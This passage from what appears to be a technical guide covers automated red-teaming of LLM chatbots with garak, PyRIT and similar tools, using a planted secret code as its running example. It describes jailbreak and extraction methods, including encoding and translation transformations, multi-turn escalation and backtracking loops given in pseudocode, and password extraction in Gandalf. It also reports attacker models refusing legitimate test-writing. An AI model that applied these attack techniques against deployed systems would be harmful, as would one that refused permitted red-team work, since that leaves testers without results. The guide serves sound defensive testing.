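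Parallelism mainly affects speed. garak can send different prompts at the same time (`parallel_attempts`) or several copies of one prompt (`parallel_requests`), and its maintainers find that the first is usually faster. Both are off by default. garak's *config* page lists both among the options that do not affect the security assessment, which is true if the endpoint treats every request separately. But if the shop's chatbot recognises customers by a cookie, parallel prompts with the same cookie could end up in one conversation.

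A random seed is a starting number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. garak sets no seed by default. Setting one helps repeat the random choices made on the tester's machine, but it does not guarantee identical replies from a remote model. Microsoft's PyRIT reference describes OpenAI's seed as a best effort to return the same result for the same request.

### Which setting takes effect

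garak reads its settings from five places. If two of them disagree, the higher one in this table takes effect. The right-hand column gives an example for the number of replies per prompt.

| Source, strongest first | Replies per prompt |
|---|---|
| Command line | not set |
| Configuration file named for this run with `--config` | not set |
| Site file, which garak loads on every run on that machine | 10 |
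| Core configuration installed with garak | 5 |
| Default in the probe's code | 1 |

Here garak requests ten replies, but a colleague who types the same command without the site file will get five. The `--list_config` option, described in garak's command reference, prints the active settings without starting a scan. The team should save that output before each run. Nobody should edit the core configuration, because the next update will overwrite it.

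Companies that package garak may add their own layer of defaults. In NVIDIA's garak container, command-line arguments take precedence over the user's configuration file, followed by the task's defaults and then the evaluation software's defaults. The sample output on the container's page has the extended detectors switched on, whereas garak's core configuration leaves them off. The container has a dry-run option that prints the final configuration and command.

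PyRIT needs an initialisation step before it can run anything. According to Microsoft's *Configuration*, this step loads environment variables with addresses and keys, selects a database for prompts and results, and sets defaults for other components. The database can be a local file, a cloud database or temporary memory, which loses the record when the program closes.

The defaults matter because a PyRIT test can use several models in different roles. A converter may use a model to rephrase prompts, and a scorer may use one to judge replies. Microsoft's example sets the temperature to 0.5 for the scorer's model and 1.1 for the converter's. Small programs called initializers set such values so the tester does not have to repeat them for each component.

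Microsoft describes three levels of precedence for PyRIT's settings. A configuration file specified for the run overrides the one in the user's home directory, and individual arguments override both. Environment variables have a separate order, in which a shared `.env` file overrides the system's values and a personal `.env.local` file overrides the shared one. Initializers run last, and a custom one can change anything set before it.

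This flexibility makes it easy to test the wrong model. An old line in `.env.local` can point a variable to a different endpoint without any change to the test script. Missing settings can be just as misleading. In a sample run in Microsoft's retry guide, PyRIT finds no model registered for judging and falls back on the default OpenAI chat adapter. That adapter is also the target in the example, so the target would be grading its own replies.

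### Calls, time and cost

Suppose the team has expanded `PlantedCode` to 40 prompts and requests five replies to each, which makes 200 calls. Adding two transformed versions of each prompt and keeping the original raises the total to 600. By default, garak sends only the transformed versions, which would make 400 calls, so the team has to switch on the setting that keeps the original prompts.

The text search for the planted code adds no calls. If the team also tested for improper refund promises, it might need a judge model to read every reply, and 600 replies would then take 1,200 calls. An attack over several turns takes many more calls. If an attacker model writes each message, the chatbot answers and a judge checks the answer, one turn takes three calls. For 40 prompts, with five conversations per prompt and ten turns per conversation, the maximum is 40 × 5 × 10 × 3 = 6,000 calls. The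 total is lower if some conversations stop early because the attack has succeeded.

The next table converts these counts into time and money, using assumed values that a tester should replace with their own. Each call takes three seconds, with a shared limit of 60 requests per minute. Input tokens cost $2 per million and output tokens cost $10 per million. Each call has 500 input tokens and 150 output tokens, and in the ten-turn attack every turn adds 250 tokens of conversation to the next input.

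| Run | Calls | One call at a time | At the rate limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 prompts, 5 replies each | 200 | 10 minutes | 3 minutes 20 seconds | $0.50 |
| With two transformed versions | 600 | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | $1.50 |
| With a judge call per reply | 1,200 | 1 hour | 20 minutes | $3.00 |
| Ten-turn attack, no transformations | 6,000 | 5 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes | $28.50 |

At three seconds per call, three parallel calls are enough to reach 60 calls per minute. More parallelism would only produce rate-limit errors. The cost of the ten-turn attack rises faster than the number of calls because the models process the growing conversation again on each turn. Without that growth, the attack would cost $15.

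Providers may also limit tokens. OpenAI measures usage in requests per minute, requests per day and tokens per minute, among other units. At 60 calls per minute, the ten-turn attack would use about 106,500 tokens per minute and the single-turn tests 39,000, so the attack could reach a token limit first.

These totals are small for one module, but a full scan makes many more calls. Garak's preferred limit is 256 prompts for probes that scale their own number of prompts. At five replies per prompt, a probe at that limit makes 1,280 calls.

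### Runs that measure the wrong thing

A scan can finish without an error message even if it tested the wrong thing. Walton warns that a badly formatted message can cause a tester to test a different layer from the one intended. The shop's team could make a simpler mistake by entering the model provider's address instead of the chatbot's. The bare model would pass every time because it has no code to leak.

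The team can catch this with two checks before the scan. It can ask a question that only the shop's chatbot could answer, such as one about the shop's returns policy. It can also set up a test copy of the chatbot without the instruction to keep the code secret, then ask that copy for the code directly. If the report then shows no leak, the fault is in the connection or the detector.

An expired session is harder to notice because the failure begins partway through the run. Suppose the 600-call test runs for 30 minutes, the access token lasts 15, and the application then returns its login page with a normal status code. Half of the replies will be login pages. If the chatbot leaks the code in 3% of real replies, the detector will find about nine leaks among all 600 and report a leak rate of 1.5%. Repeating the returns-policy question at intervals would show when the session ended.

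Similar errors arise when a framework treats a missing answer as a safe one. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes an assessment in which a judge model normally classifies each reply. If the endpoint returns an error code, however, the assessment marks the prompt as rejected without running the judge. Red Hat defines "rejected" as an explicit refusal, which indicates that safety controls are working. Errors from an overloaded server could therefore improve a model's score.

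Promptfoo may instead treat an error page as the model's reply. According to Promptfoo's *HTTP/HTTPS API*, when the user has not specified how to extract the reply, the tool tries to read the response as JSON and returns the raw text if that fails. A detector searching for KESTREL-4417 would not find it in an error page and would record a pass.

An empty reply can count as a pass or a failure, depending on the test. NVIDIA notes that garak's blank dummy generator fails any test that requires an answer, such as one where the model should refute a false claim. The same generator would pass `PlantedCode`. If a filter blanks replies that contain the code, PyRIT will resend the prompt until it gets some text, so the final figures may leave out the blocked leaks.

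The team should count answers, deliberate blocks and technical errors separately. If the shop's own filter blocks a leak, the protection has worked and the attempt belongs in the total. A call that fails because of a login problem or an overloaded server doesn't test the protection, so it should be left out. If 200 calls produce six leaks and 50 technical errors, the leak rate is six out of 150 valid attempts, or 4%. Including the errors would incorrectly lower it to 3%.

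### Build pipelines and disconnected machines

Many software teams have a build pipeline, a series of automatic checks that runs whenever someone changes the product. Adding a scan to the pipeline can catch a new system prompt or model that weakens the chatbot. garak includes a `fast` configuration, which runs a selection of light probes and skips the extended detectors. A team could use it on every change and run the full scan nightly or at each release.

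The team also has to decide which result stops a release. In garak, one bad reply is enough for a FAIL, so the result depends partly on chance. If the chatbot leaks the code in 0.5% of replies, a 200-reply test will fail about 63% of the time, and the same chatbot can fail one run and pass the next. Blocking the release after one leak is still reasonable for a real secret. For milder failures, the team could set a maximum failure rate and repeat borderline runs with more replies.

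Red Hat documents a complete pipeline built around garak, although it labels the feature a Technology Preview and advises against production use. The user submits a JSON request to an evaluation service or starts the pipeline from a Python script. A model then writes test prompts for each category of harm. The pipeline first sends these prompts to the target unchanged, then tries stronger attacks only with the ones the target refuses. It stores the results and can also copy them to MLflow, a tool for comparing experiments.

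By default, the pipeline can reuse generated prompts in later runs with the same categories, and users can also supply a fixed set. Using the same prompts makes comparisons between builds fairer, because new prompts could themselves change the score.

The keys are stored in a Kubernetes secret, which is protected storage on the cluster (the group of machines that runs the pipeline). The pipeline looks for a key specific to each model's role, then for a general one. If it finds neither, it uses the word "DUMMY". This can be convenient for private endpoints that need no key. If an endpoint does need one, every request could return a login error, which the assessment would mark as rejected. The error log is worth checking if a first run has no successful attacks.

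Red Hat's translation attack normally downloads its translation models during the run. On a cluster without internet access, an administrator has to either download the models in advance and copy them to storage the cluster can reach, or leave out the attack. Without it, the report cannot show whether the target's protections depend on the language. The target and judge models also need endpoints reachable from inside the cluster.

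Walton faces a smaller version of the same restriction when clients insist that he test from a machine they provide. Most tools need many extra packages, which he usually installs in a container or virtual machine, but he may not be able to do that on a client's computer. LLMHaxor runs from the user's home directory without special permissions and works with small models on an ordinary processor. A small model may write weaker attacks and judge replies less accurately, so a report should name the model used.

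Interrupted runs are common in pipelines. PyRIT can resume a scenario and skip the objectives it has already completed, provided the configuration is the same. If the provider updated the model during the interruption, the results from before and after it come from different versions of the model.

### What to record

For someone else to repeat the shop's test, the team needs to keep:

- the framework's version, the code of any modules the team wrote, and the full active configuration, without keys
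- the endpoint's address, the date and time, and the exact model version behind the chatbot
- the system prompt, the tools and documents available to the chatbot, and which filters were on
- every prompt in its final form, after any translation or encoding
- the temperature, maximum length, replies per prompt, seed and degree of parallelism
- the detector and its threshold, and the version and instructions of any judge or attacker model
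- all replies, with retries, blocks and technical errors marked separately

garak's detailed log covers part of this list, but it cannot show the system prompt or filters behind someone else's endpoint. The log has two entries for each attempt, one when the replies arrive and another after the detector has run, so a simple line count gives twice the real number of attempts. Errors go into a separate file that continues from one run to the next, and the team has to pick out the entries for the right date.

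Even with all of this, a second run will not reproduce the same replies. If the chatbot's true leak rate is 3%, most 200-reply tests will find between one and eleven leaks. A colleague who finds nine leaks where the team found six has no reason to think the chatbot changed.

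## Transforming prompts and running attacks over several turns

So far, the shop's team has sent each `PlantedCode` prompt as written and judged the chatbot's reply. A hostile customer can also make the same request in another language or in an encoded form, and can keep talking after the chatbot refuses. Frameworks use transformations to imitate the altered requests, and attacks that run over several turns to imitate the continued conversation.

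### Transformations as functions

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, which presents an automated red-teaming agent from the security company Dreadnode, defines a transformation as a function that takes a prompt and returns a changed version of it. PyRIT's converters can also change the medium. Microsoft's *Converters* lists some that turn text into speech, an image or a Word document. garak's buffs are slightly broader. According to *garak*, a buff takes an attempt and returns one or more alternatives, and can change the model's settings as well as the prompt.

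| Class | What it changes | What a new failure may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | the characters | the protections depend on recognising words |
| Translation | the language | the safety training is weaker in that language |
| Rephrasing | the wording or tone | the protections depend on particular phrases |
| Framing | the situation around the request | a role or story can override the instructions |
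| Change of medium | text becomes an image, audio or a document | the filters check only typed text |

The Dreadnode paper explains that these changes can work because models get most of their safety training on English text in ordinary formatting. A model may therefore refuse a request in that form but accept it in another language or format.

Testers can stack transformations, using the output of one as the input of the next. If t₁ uses a language model to rephrase a prompt p and t₂ puts hyphens between the letters, then t₂(t₁(p)) is the rephrased prompt with hyphens. In the opposite order, t₁(t₂(p)), the model has to rephrase hyphenated letters, which may produce nonsense. Microsoft demonstrates this with a harmless question about cutting down a tree. As a rule, transformations that depend on the text's meaning should come before those that disguise it. Some pairs give the same result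 in either order, such as reversing a text and replacing each letter with another.

No team can try every stack of converters. Microsoft's May 2026 list has 82, of which 63 turn text into other text. Those 63 give 3,906 ordered pairs, so testing every pair on 40 prompts with five replies each would take 781,200 calls. The shop's team would do better to pick one or two transformations from each class that its customers could plausibly use.

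Encodings such as Base64 and ROT13 don't need a language model and always give the same output for the same input. Random capitalization doesn't need a model either, but its output changes from run to run unless the tester fixes a seed. Translation and rephrasing usually do require a model. Microsoft's *Converters with LLMs* advises testers to prefer a static method if one exists, because model-based converters are much slower. The Dreadnode paper argues for using a model because its rewrites are more natural and closer to what real attackers write. A team that wants both realism and repeatability can generate a batch of rewrites once and reuse it.

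A transformation can also make the request unintelligible. One PyRIT converter keeps only the first letter of each word, which reduces the question about the tree to eight letters. If the target fails to answer those letters, that doesn't show that it resisted the attack.

### Why PyRIT stores both versions of a prompt

Suppose the shop's chatbot passes a test with translated prompts. The team needs the translated text to check whether it still contains the request for the code, and the original to compare the results with those of the untranslated prompt. With a deterministic encoding, the team could compute one text from the other, but a model may translate the same sentence differently the next time. Microsoft's PyRIT therefore records both texts for every message in its memory, along with the converters it applied.

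PyRIT does the same for replies, which converters can also transform. In Microsoft's example, one converter translates a question about the capital of France into French, the model answers in French, and a second converter translates the answer into English. The record includes the original and translated versions of both the question and the answer.

If the chatbot translates its whole answer into French, KESTREL-4417 could come back as CRÉCERELLE-4417, and the shop's detector would miss it when searching for the exact code. Translating the reply into English might restore "kestrel" or might produce "falcon". The team could search both the original reply and its English translation for the number alone, or plant a code that contains no dictionary word.

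### The multi-turn loop

In a multi-turn attack, the target receives several messages in one conversation. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* claims that such attacks tend to elicit harm more reliably than single messages but require more requests. One exception is RedQueen, the multi-turn method that mostly failed in the OpenRT comparison.

The simplest version follows a fixed script. PyRIT's fixed-script attack sends every message on the list, even if an early one succeeds, and then scores only the last reply. If the shop's chatbot leaked the code in the second of five replies and did not repeat it, the attack would count as a failure, and the team would have to search the stored conversation to find the leak.

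An adaptive attack uses an attacker model to write each message in response to the last reply. The general loop looks like this:

```
attacker_notes = objective
conversation = new session with the target
turns = 0
backtracks = 0

while turns < max_turns:
    message = attacker proposes a message, using attacker_notes
    reply = target answers transform(message) in conversation
    score, reason = detector compares reply with objective
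    save message, transformed message, reply, score and reason

    if score reaches the threshold:
        stop and report success

    add message, reply, score and reason to attacker_notes

    if reply is a refusal and backtracks < max_backtracks:
        remove this exchange from conversation
        backtracks = backtracks + 1
    else:
        turns = turns + 1

stop and report failure
```

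The controller runs this loop and can continue, backtrack or stop after each reply. Backtracking removes the refused exchange from the target's conversation, so the target's next answer doesn't build on its own refusal. The attacker's notes still contain the exchange, so the attacker can try something else.

In this version, the detector runs before the controller checks for a refusal, because a chatbot can leak a secret while refusing to share it, for example by apologising that it is not allowed to reveal KESTREL-4417. PyRIT's Crescendo attack starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually. According to Microsoft, it checks for a refusal, and backtracks if it finds one, before it scores progress, so anyone using it to look for a planted code should also search the discarded replies.

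Crescendo allows ten turns and ten backtracks by default. With those limits, the loop above could send 20 messages, because a refused message uses up a backtrack instead of a turn. This raises the maximum for a ten-turn conversation from 30 calls to 60.

Backtracking also requires that the tester can edit the conversation. If the shop's chatbot keeps the conversation on its own server, like the stateful targets in Palo Alto Networks' *Multi-Turn Conversations*, the team cannot delete a refusal. The team can open a new session and resend the earlier messages, but the chatbot may answer them differently.

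Other attacks explore several conversations at once. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker writes several candidate messages, the detector scores the replies, and the controller drops the weakest branches before the next round. PAIR, a simpler related method, refines separate streams without branching. By default, PyRIT runs PAIR with three streams of up to five attempts each, for a maximum of 15 attempts per objective.

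A scoring error matters more in a search like this because it can end the attack or prune a promising branch. In one of Microsoft's sample runs, PyRIT recorded a success because the judge model scored a reply at 0.85, above the threshold of 0.7. The judge's explanation, however, described the reply as not directly addressing the task.

PyRIT can also try different attacks on the same objective in sequence, stopping by default at the first success. This saves calls but makes the attacks hard to compare. The second attack runs only on objectives where the first failed, so its success rate will look worse than if it had run on all of them.

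### What memory has to hold

A model behind a plain chat interface doesn't remember earlier requests, so the framework has to resend the conversation with each new message. This is one reason Microsoft gave PyRIT a memory component. The attacker needs a separate history. LangWatch, which makes testing tools for AI agents, documents this arrangement in *Module scenario.red_team_agent*. The target's history has only ordinary user and assistant messages, and the attacker's private history holds everything else, including the scores and the attacker's strategy. If the target could read these, it could detect the attack, and the test would no longer resemble a conversation with a customer.

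Besides the prompts, errors and settings that any test should record, a multi-turn test needs the following. PyRIT has fields for most of it.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Conversation ID, and each message's role and position | rebuilding the conversation |
| Source of each reply | separating the target's words from simulated ones |
| Discarded branches and refused messages | counting all the attempts behind one success |
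| Scores, with the judge's explanations | reviewing the judge's decisions |

PyRIT can start an attack with a simulated conversation in which the attacker model writes both sides. The real target then receives the exchange as if it had taken part. PyRIT labels the simulated replies in memory. Without that label, a reviewer could mistake them for the target's own.

PyRIT computes a hash of a component's settings, a short fingerprint that changes whenever those settings change. A second hash ignores operational details such as the endpoint's address, so testers can group equivalent runs on different servers. Neither hash changes when a provider silently updates a model but keeps its name.

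### Three models, three configurations

An adaptive attack usually involves an attacker model, a target and a judge model, and PyRIT has separate settings for each. Microsoft recommends an attacker without content moderation, because a moderated model may refuse to write adversarial prompts. The target, however, should have the same filters that customers encounter. If the team used the same configuration for both, it would either weaken the attack or test the target with different filters from those customers encounter.

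Separate settings also let the team change one role at a time. If the shop's leak rate rises from 3% to 8% after the team switches to a stronger attacker model, the chatbot may not have changed.

Using one model as both attacker and judge is cheaper, but the model may then make the same mistakes in both roles. If the attacker misinterprets the objective and attempts an easier one, a judge based on the same model may score the easier result as a success.

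Someone should also read the attacker model's output. A tester at the security company NCC Group routed PyRIT's traffic through a proxy to watch the models interact. The tester's article, *Proxying PyRIT for fun and profit*, recommends monitoring the attacker's output closely because language models can make things up.

### Two early experiments

Gandalf is an online game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password, with stronger defences at each level. It closely resembles the shop's test, and success is just as easy to verify. In an early trial, PyRIT used an attacker model as the player and recovered the passwords for levels 1 to 4.

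The trial showed that the loop could extract a secret without a person writing each message. It is weaker evidence of how often such attacks succeed, because a list of solved levels doesn't give a success rate. The game also has harder levels than these four, and its designers built it for people to beat. A company's chatbot may be better or worse defended.

To build their attack-generating model, Garak's developers selected conversations from the Anthropic data mentioned earlier in which a detector had found toxic replies. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the human red teamer's turns in these conversations. They then ran it against seven models, with five exchanges per conversation. A classifier scored each reply between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counted as toxic.

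| Target | Toxic replies |
|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 26.7% |
| GPT-2 | 17.0% |
| GPT-3 | 10.5% |
| Wizard uncensored | 5.7% |
| Vicuna | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0% |

The samples were small, and their exact size is unclear. Derczynski and colleagues give ten conversations per model in their text and 20 in the table's caption, which would mean 50 or 100 replies, but neither number fits a rate such as 2.9%. With about 100 replies, GPT-3.5 would have produced one toxic reply and GPT-4 three, a difference too small to rank them.

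The table also has no column for the same models in ordinary conversation, so readers cannot separate the attacker's effect from each model's usual behaviour. Wizard uncensored, a model trained not to refuse, did better than GPT-3, which suggests that the test measured both how well a model resists an unpleasant conversation and how readily it imitates one. The attacker's messages were so toxic that Cohere's service rejected them, so the developers could not get full results for Cohere's models.

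Both experiments are now history. They established that a model could play the attacker, and their success rates don't apply to current systems.

### An agent that composes the attacks

In PyRIT and garak, a person decides which attacks to run. Dreadnode's agent, which the company described in May 2026, chooses them itself. The operator writes an objective in plain language, and the agent picks from a catalogue of more than 45 attack strategies and 450 transformations, writes a Python script, runs it and summarises the results.

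Dreadnode tested the agent on Llama Scout, a mid-size model that Meta released in April 2025. The test covered 68 objectives related to harmful content and bias, and used three attack types: gradual escalation, a tree search and a related graph search. The agent ran attacks with four transformations and also without any. In about three hours, it carried out 674 attacks with 7,727 trials, and the operator wrote no code.

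The paper reports a success rate of 85%, which matches 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks. This is a generous definition of success, because the paper labels only 401 attacks as jailbreaks and 20 as partial successes. It labels the other 253 as refusals, so at least 152 of the findings must come from attacks labelled as refusals. Counting only full jailbreaks, the success rate is 59.5%.

The breakdown by attack is also hard to reconcile with the 85% total. The paper gives 100% for gradual escalation, 100% for the graph search and 96% for the tree search, so their weighted average can't be below 96%. The percentages by attack probably use a different denominator, such as objectives instead of attacks.

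The comparison between transformations is more useful, although it may have the same problem. Attacks without transformation succeeded 80% of the time, and those with Base64 encoding 75%. Encoding did not help here, and most objectives could be achieved without it. A tester who had not also run the untransformed attacks would have missed this.

The same Moonshot AI model served as both attacker and judge, so the scores have the weakness described above. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that a result on a mid-size open model is weak evidence about the most capable current systems. The experiment supports the narrower claim that one person can now launch hundreds of varied attacks in an afternoon.

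Dreadnode did not establish how much time the agent saves. The paper's subtitle refers to a reduction "from weeks to hours", but the company did not run a controlled comparison with expert testers, and it writes in the paper that a comprehensive assessment would take days. It also has a commercial interest in the result, since operators need access to its platform. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, a co-author of the paper, told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long, context-dependent attacks and at newer attack surfaces with little history to draw on.

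Some other evidence also favours automation. The Dreadnode paper cites a 2025 analysis of 214,271 attack attempts on 30 challenges, and the two works share two authors. Automated approaches succeeded in 69.5% of cases and manual ones in 47.6%. If the more skilled participants were also more likely to automate, part of that gap reflects their skill.

For a team like the shop's, the main benefit of an agent is less set-up work. The team would not need to learn the names and parameters of dozens of attacks, and it could ask for a different approach without rebuilding the test. But coverage is less predictable. Testing all 68 objectives with three attacks and five transformation settings would have taken 1,020 attacks, so Dreadnode's 674 covered at most two-thirds of the combinations. An agent may also misunderstand the objective or choose a poor strategy, according to the paper.

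Because the agent produces ordinary scripts, the team can limit this problem by letting the agent explore, then saving the scripts that found something and running them unchanged on every later version of the chatbot. The team should also list the combinations it wanted to test and check them against the log, since the agent's summary may cover only what it chose to run.

Dheekonda said that the model directing the agent sometimes refused to write legitimate tests because it treated the operator's objective as harmful. According to Help Net Security, Dreadnode chose the Moonshot model as attacker and judge because models with stricter safety training refused to write attacks in sensitive categories such as self-harm.

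Refusals by the attacker model can make a target look safer than it is. If the attacker refuses to write a message, the target receives nothing, and a controller that doesn't check for this may record a failed attack. This is most likely to happen in the most dangerous categories, where a false pass matters most. The log should record whether the attacker or the target refused, and the report should list as untested any category the attacker would not attempt.

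## Deciding whether an attack succeeded and reading the scores

The text search for KESTREL-4417 catches a leak only if the code appears verbatim. If the chatbot puts spaces between the characters or turns the code into a riddle, the customer still gets the secret, but the report shows a pass. To catch disguised leaks, the team needs a detector that can interpret language, and such detectors also make mistakes.

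### String rules, classifiers and judge models

| Detector | How it works | Cost per reply | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| String rule | searches for a word, phrase or pattern | almost none | misses unexpected wording; ignores context |
| Trained classifier | scores a reply for certain kinds of content, such as toxicity | a little computing time, or a call to a moderation service | misses content outside its categories; flags refusals that mention the topic |
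| Judge model | applies written instructions to the reply | at least one model call | misapplies the instructions; verdicts vary with wording, model version and cutoff |

String rules work best when a failure has a fixed form, such as a reply that contains a planted code. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes two errors in cases without a fixed form. One rule counted a reply as safe because it contained the word "unethical", although the model was announcing that it would produce unethical content. Another rule missed a successful jailbreak because the reply left out a colon.

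Judge models can handle such cases but fail in other ways. In one of Brokman and colleagues' examples, the target gave a refusal and a harmful answer side by side. The judge identified the harmful half but passed the reply because it also contained a refusal. In another, the judge failed a plain refusal because a model-generated requirement said the application must offer users a way to report problems, and the refusal didn't mention one.

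In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight detectors on the same replies from two older open models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attack was GCG, which uses an optimisation procedure to find text to append to a request. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 replies by hand and counted 48 successes, or 4.6%. The table shows four of the detectors, with success rates calculated from the published error counts.

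| Detector | Successes found, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench (classifier) | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation found only 13 of the 48 successes, but its rate is closer to the human figure than Llama Guard 3's because its false alarms offset its misses. A plausible total is therefore poor evidence that a detector works, and checking one requires comparing its verdict on each reply with a human's.

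The other four detectors were judge prompts, all given to GPT-4o. The best one asked for a yes-or-no verdict and stated its criteria. Its Cohen's kappa against the human labels was 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Another prompt asked for a score from 1 to 5. For the same replies and judge scores, the ASR was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% when only a score of 5 did.

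Some of these disagreements are about what counts as a success. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the best judge prompt treated it as parody. The model had complied with the request, but hardly anyone would have believed the story. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Their human labels also reflect one annotator's criterion, so the error counts above depend on it.

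The shop's team should likewise decide before the scan whether it counts as a failure if the chatbot confirms that a secret code exists or reveals only the number. Otherwise the judge model will decide, and it may apply a different standard from one reply to the next.

### ASR as a function of target and detector

For N prompts x₁ to x_N, a target M and a detector E that returns 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the attack success rate is:

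```
ASR(M, E) = [E(x₁, M(x₁)) + ... + E(x_N, M(x_N))] / N
```

The attack success rate depends on the prompts, the target and the detector. In late 2024, Brokman and colleagues tested the scanners garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval. On the same model, Command R, the jailbreak success rate was 73% with garak, 57% with Giskard, 51% with CyberSecEval and 8% with PyRIT. Each scanner used its own attacks and its own detectors, so these figures cannot show whether the attacks or the detectors caused the gap.

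To check the detectors, the researchers labelled more than a thousand replies by hand. In the worst case, garak's detectors misclassified 37%. The scanners that used judge models, PyRIT and Giskard, came out more reliable than those that used fixed rules. PyRIT's lead is less certain than it looks, because some of its margins of error are implausibly small. One is 0.1% for a category of 20 prompts, where misjudging a single prompt would give 5%. All four tools have also changed since the study.

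In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) isolated the detector's effect by holding the attacks and replies fixed. They ran 25 attack categories from garak 0.13.2 against Mistral-Small, CommandA and GPT-5-mini at temperature 0. Each run used up to 100 prompts per category, and three runs per model produced about 23,000 prompt-reply pairs in total. They then marked the same replies with garak's default detectors, which mostly follow fixed rules, and with a judge model, Grok-4.1, given one general set of instructions. The paper shares authors with Brokman and colleagues' paper, and both teams work at Fujitsu.

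The disagreement rate D is the share of replies that the two detectors label differently. The researchers treated a category as unstable if D exceeded 0.05, a threshold they chose as a practical trigger for closer inspection. D exceeded 0.05 in 22 of the 25 categories and 0.50 in six. It ranged from 0.013 for `continuation` to 0.97 for `misleading`, which tests whether a model accepts false claims.

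Disagreement doesn't show which detector is right, so Erez and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.2, to produce reference labels for the 22 unstable categories. It was given the attack's goal, the prompt and the reply, but not the earlier verdicts. Garak's detectors matched these labels 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 matched them 89% of the time, though accuracy varied widely around the average.

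| garak category | Default detector | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| `misleading` (false claims) | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| `malwaregen` (malicious code) | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| `dan` ("do anything now" prompts) | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| `topic` (controversial subjects) | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| `leakreplay` (repeating training data) | 88.0% | 79.0% |

Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right about half the time. An accuracy of 2% means that garak's detector and GPT-5.2 almost always gave opposite answers, which is more likely to result from different criteria or a reversed label than from ordinary errors. Both detectors did poorly in the `topic` category. Erez and colleagues suggest that the attack's definition of success may be ambiguous in such cases.

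The accuracy figures depend on how reliable GPT-5.2's labels are. The first author labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them (kappa 0.85). In ten of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 labelled the reply a success and he did not. This is reassuring, but it is one person's judgement on an average of eight replies per category. Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 may also share biases that inflate their agreement. The finding that detectors disagree in most categories does not depend on the reference labels.

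Erez and colleagues also report that an ASR can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the detector. They calculate this range from the share of replies on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagree. The figure is better read as an upper bound than as a typical shift, because the ASR would move that far only if all the disagreements went the same way.

Using Grok-4.1 for every category added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15, but most of the improvement cost much less. Replacing the few detectors where the gain was largest raised accuracy from 72% to 81.9% for $0.15, and replacing the next group raised it to 88.6% for $1.66. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 replacements, because garak's own detectors were more accurate in four categories. A majority vote of three judge models reached 88.1%, slightly less than Grok-4.1 alone, so adding judges does not necessarily help.

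### From replies to prompts: hit@k

Suppose the shop's team runs the expanded `PlantedCode` with 40 prompts and five replies to each, and a judge model checks the replies for open and disguised leaks. For now, assume the judge's verdicts are correct.

| Prompts | Leaks in five replies | Total leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 |

Pooling all the replies gives an ASR of 30 out of 200, or 15%. But a customer who gets a refusal can ask again. The measure hit@k estimates the chance that at least one of k replies to the same prompt is a failure, averaged over prompts. According to garak's *Reporting*, the calculation follows pass@k, an estimator from research on code-writing models. For a prompt with n replies, c of them failures, it is:

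```
hit@k = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose only safe ones. If fewer than k replies are safe, the second number is zero and hit@k is 1. With two tries at a prompt that leaked once in five replies, there are ten possible pairs, six of them safe, so hit@2 is 1 − 6/10 = 40%. For a prompt that leaked twice, it is 1 − 3/10 = 70%. The average over all 40 prompts is:

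```
hit@2 = (20 × 0 + 10 × 0.40 + 10 × 0.70) / 40 = 27.5%
hit@5 = (20 × 0 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 1) / 40 = 50%
```

The same 200 replies give 15%, 27.5% or 50%, depending on how many tries the attacker gets. garak always reports hit@k for the full number of replies per prompt, and hit@1 by default. It leaves out prompts for which the detector could score too few replies. In the log, the "absolute score" is a pass rate but hit@k is a failure rate, so readers need to check which kind each number is.

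An attacker who already knows which prompts work can beat the average success rate. If a prompt leaks in two of every five replies on average, sending it five times will produce at least one leak about 92% of the time. The team should collect new replies to its ten worst prompts, because some of them probably leaked twice by luck.

Comparing scores with different values of k can make one attack look better than another even if it isn't. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its new method and 31% for GCG. The new method had 392 chances to succeed on each request, one per reply, while GCG had only one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

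They also tried sending 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2, up to 50 times each at a high temperature. This succeeded on 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, with a similar number of tries but a slightly different judge. A tester who reports hit@5 for a jailbreak should therefore also report hit@5 for the plain request.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

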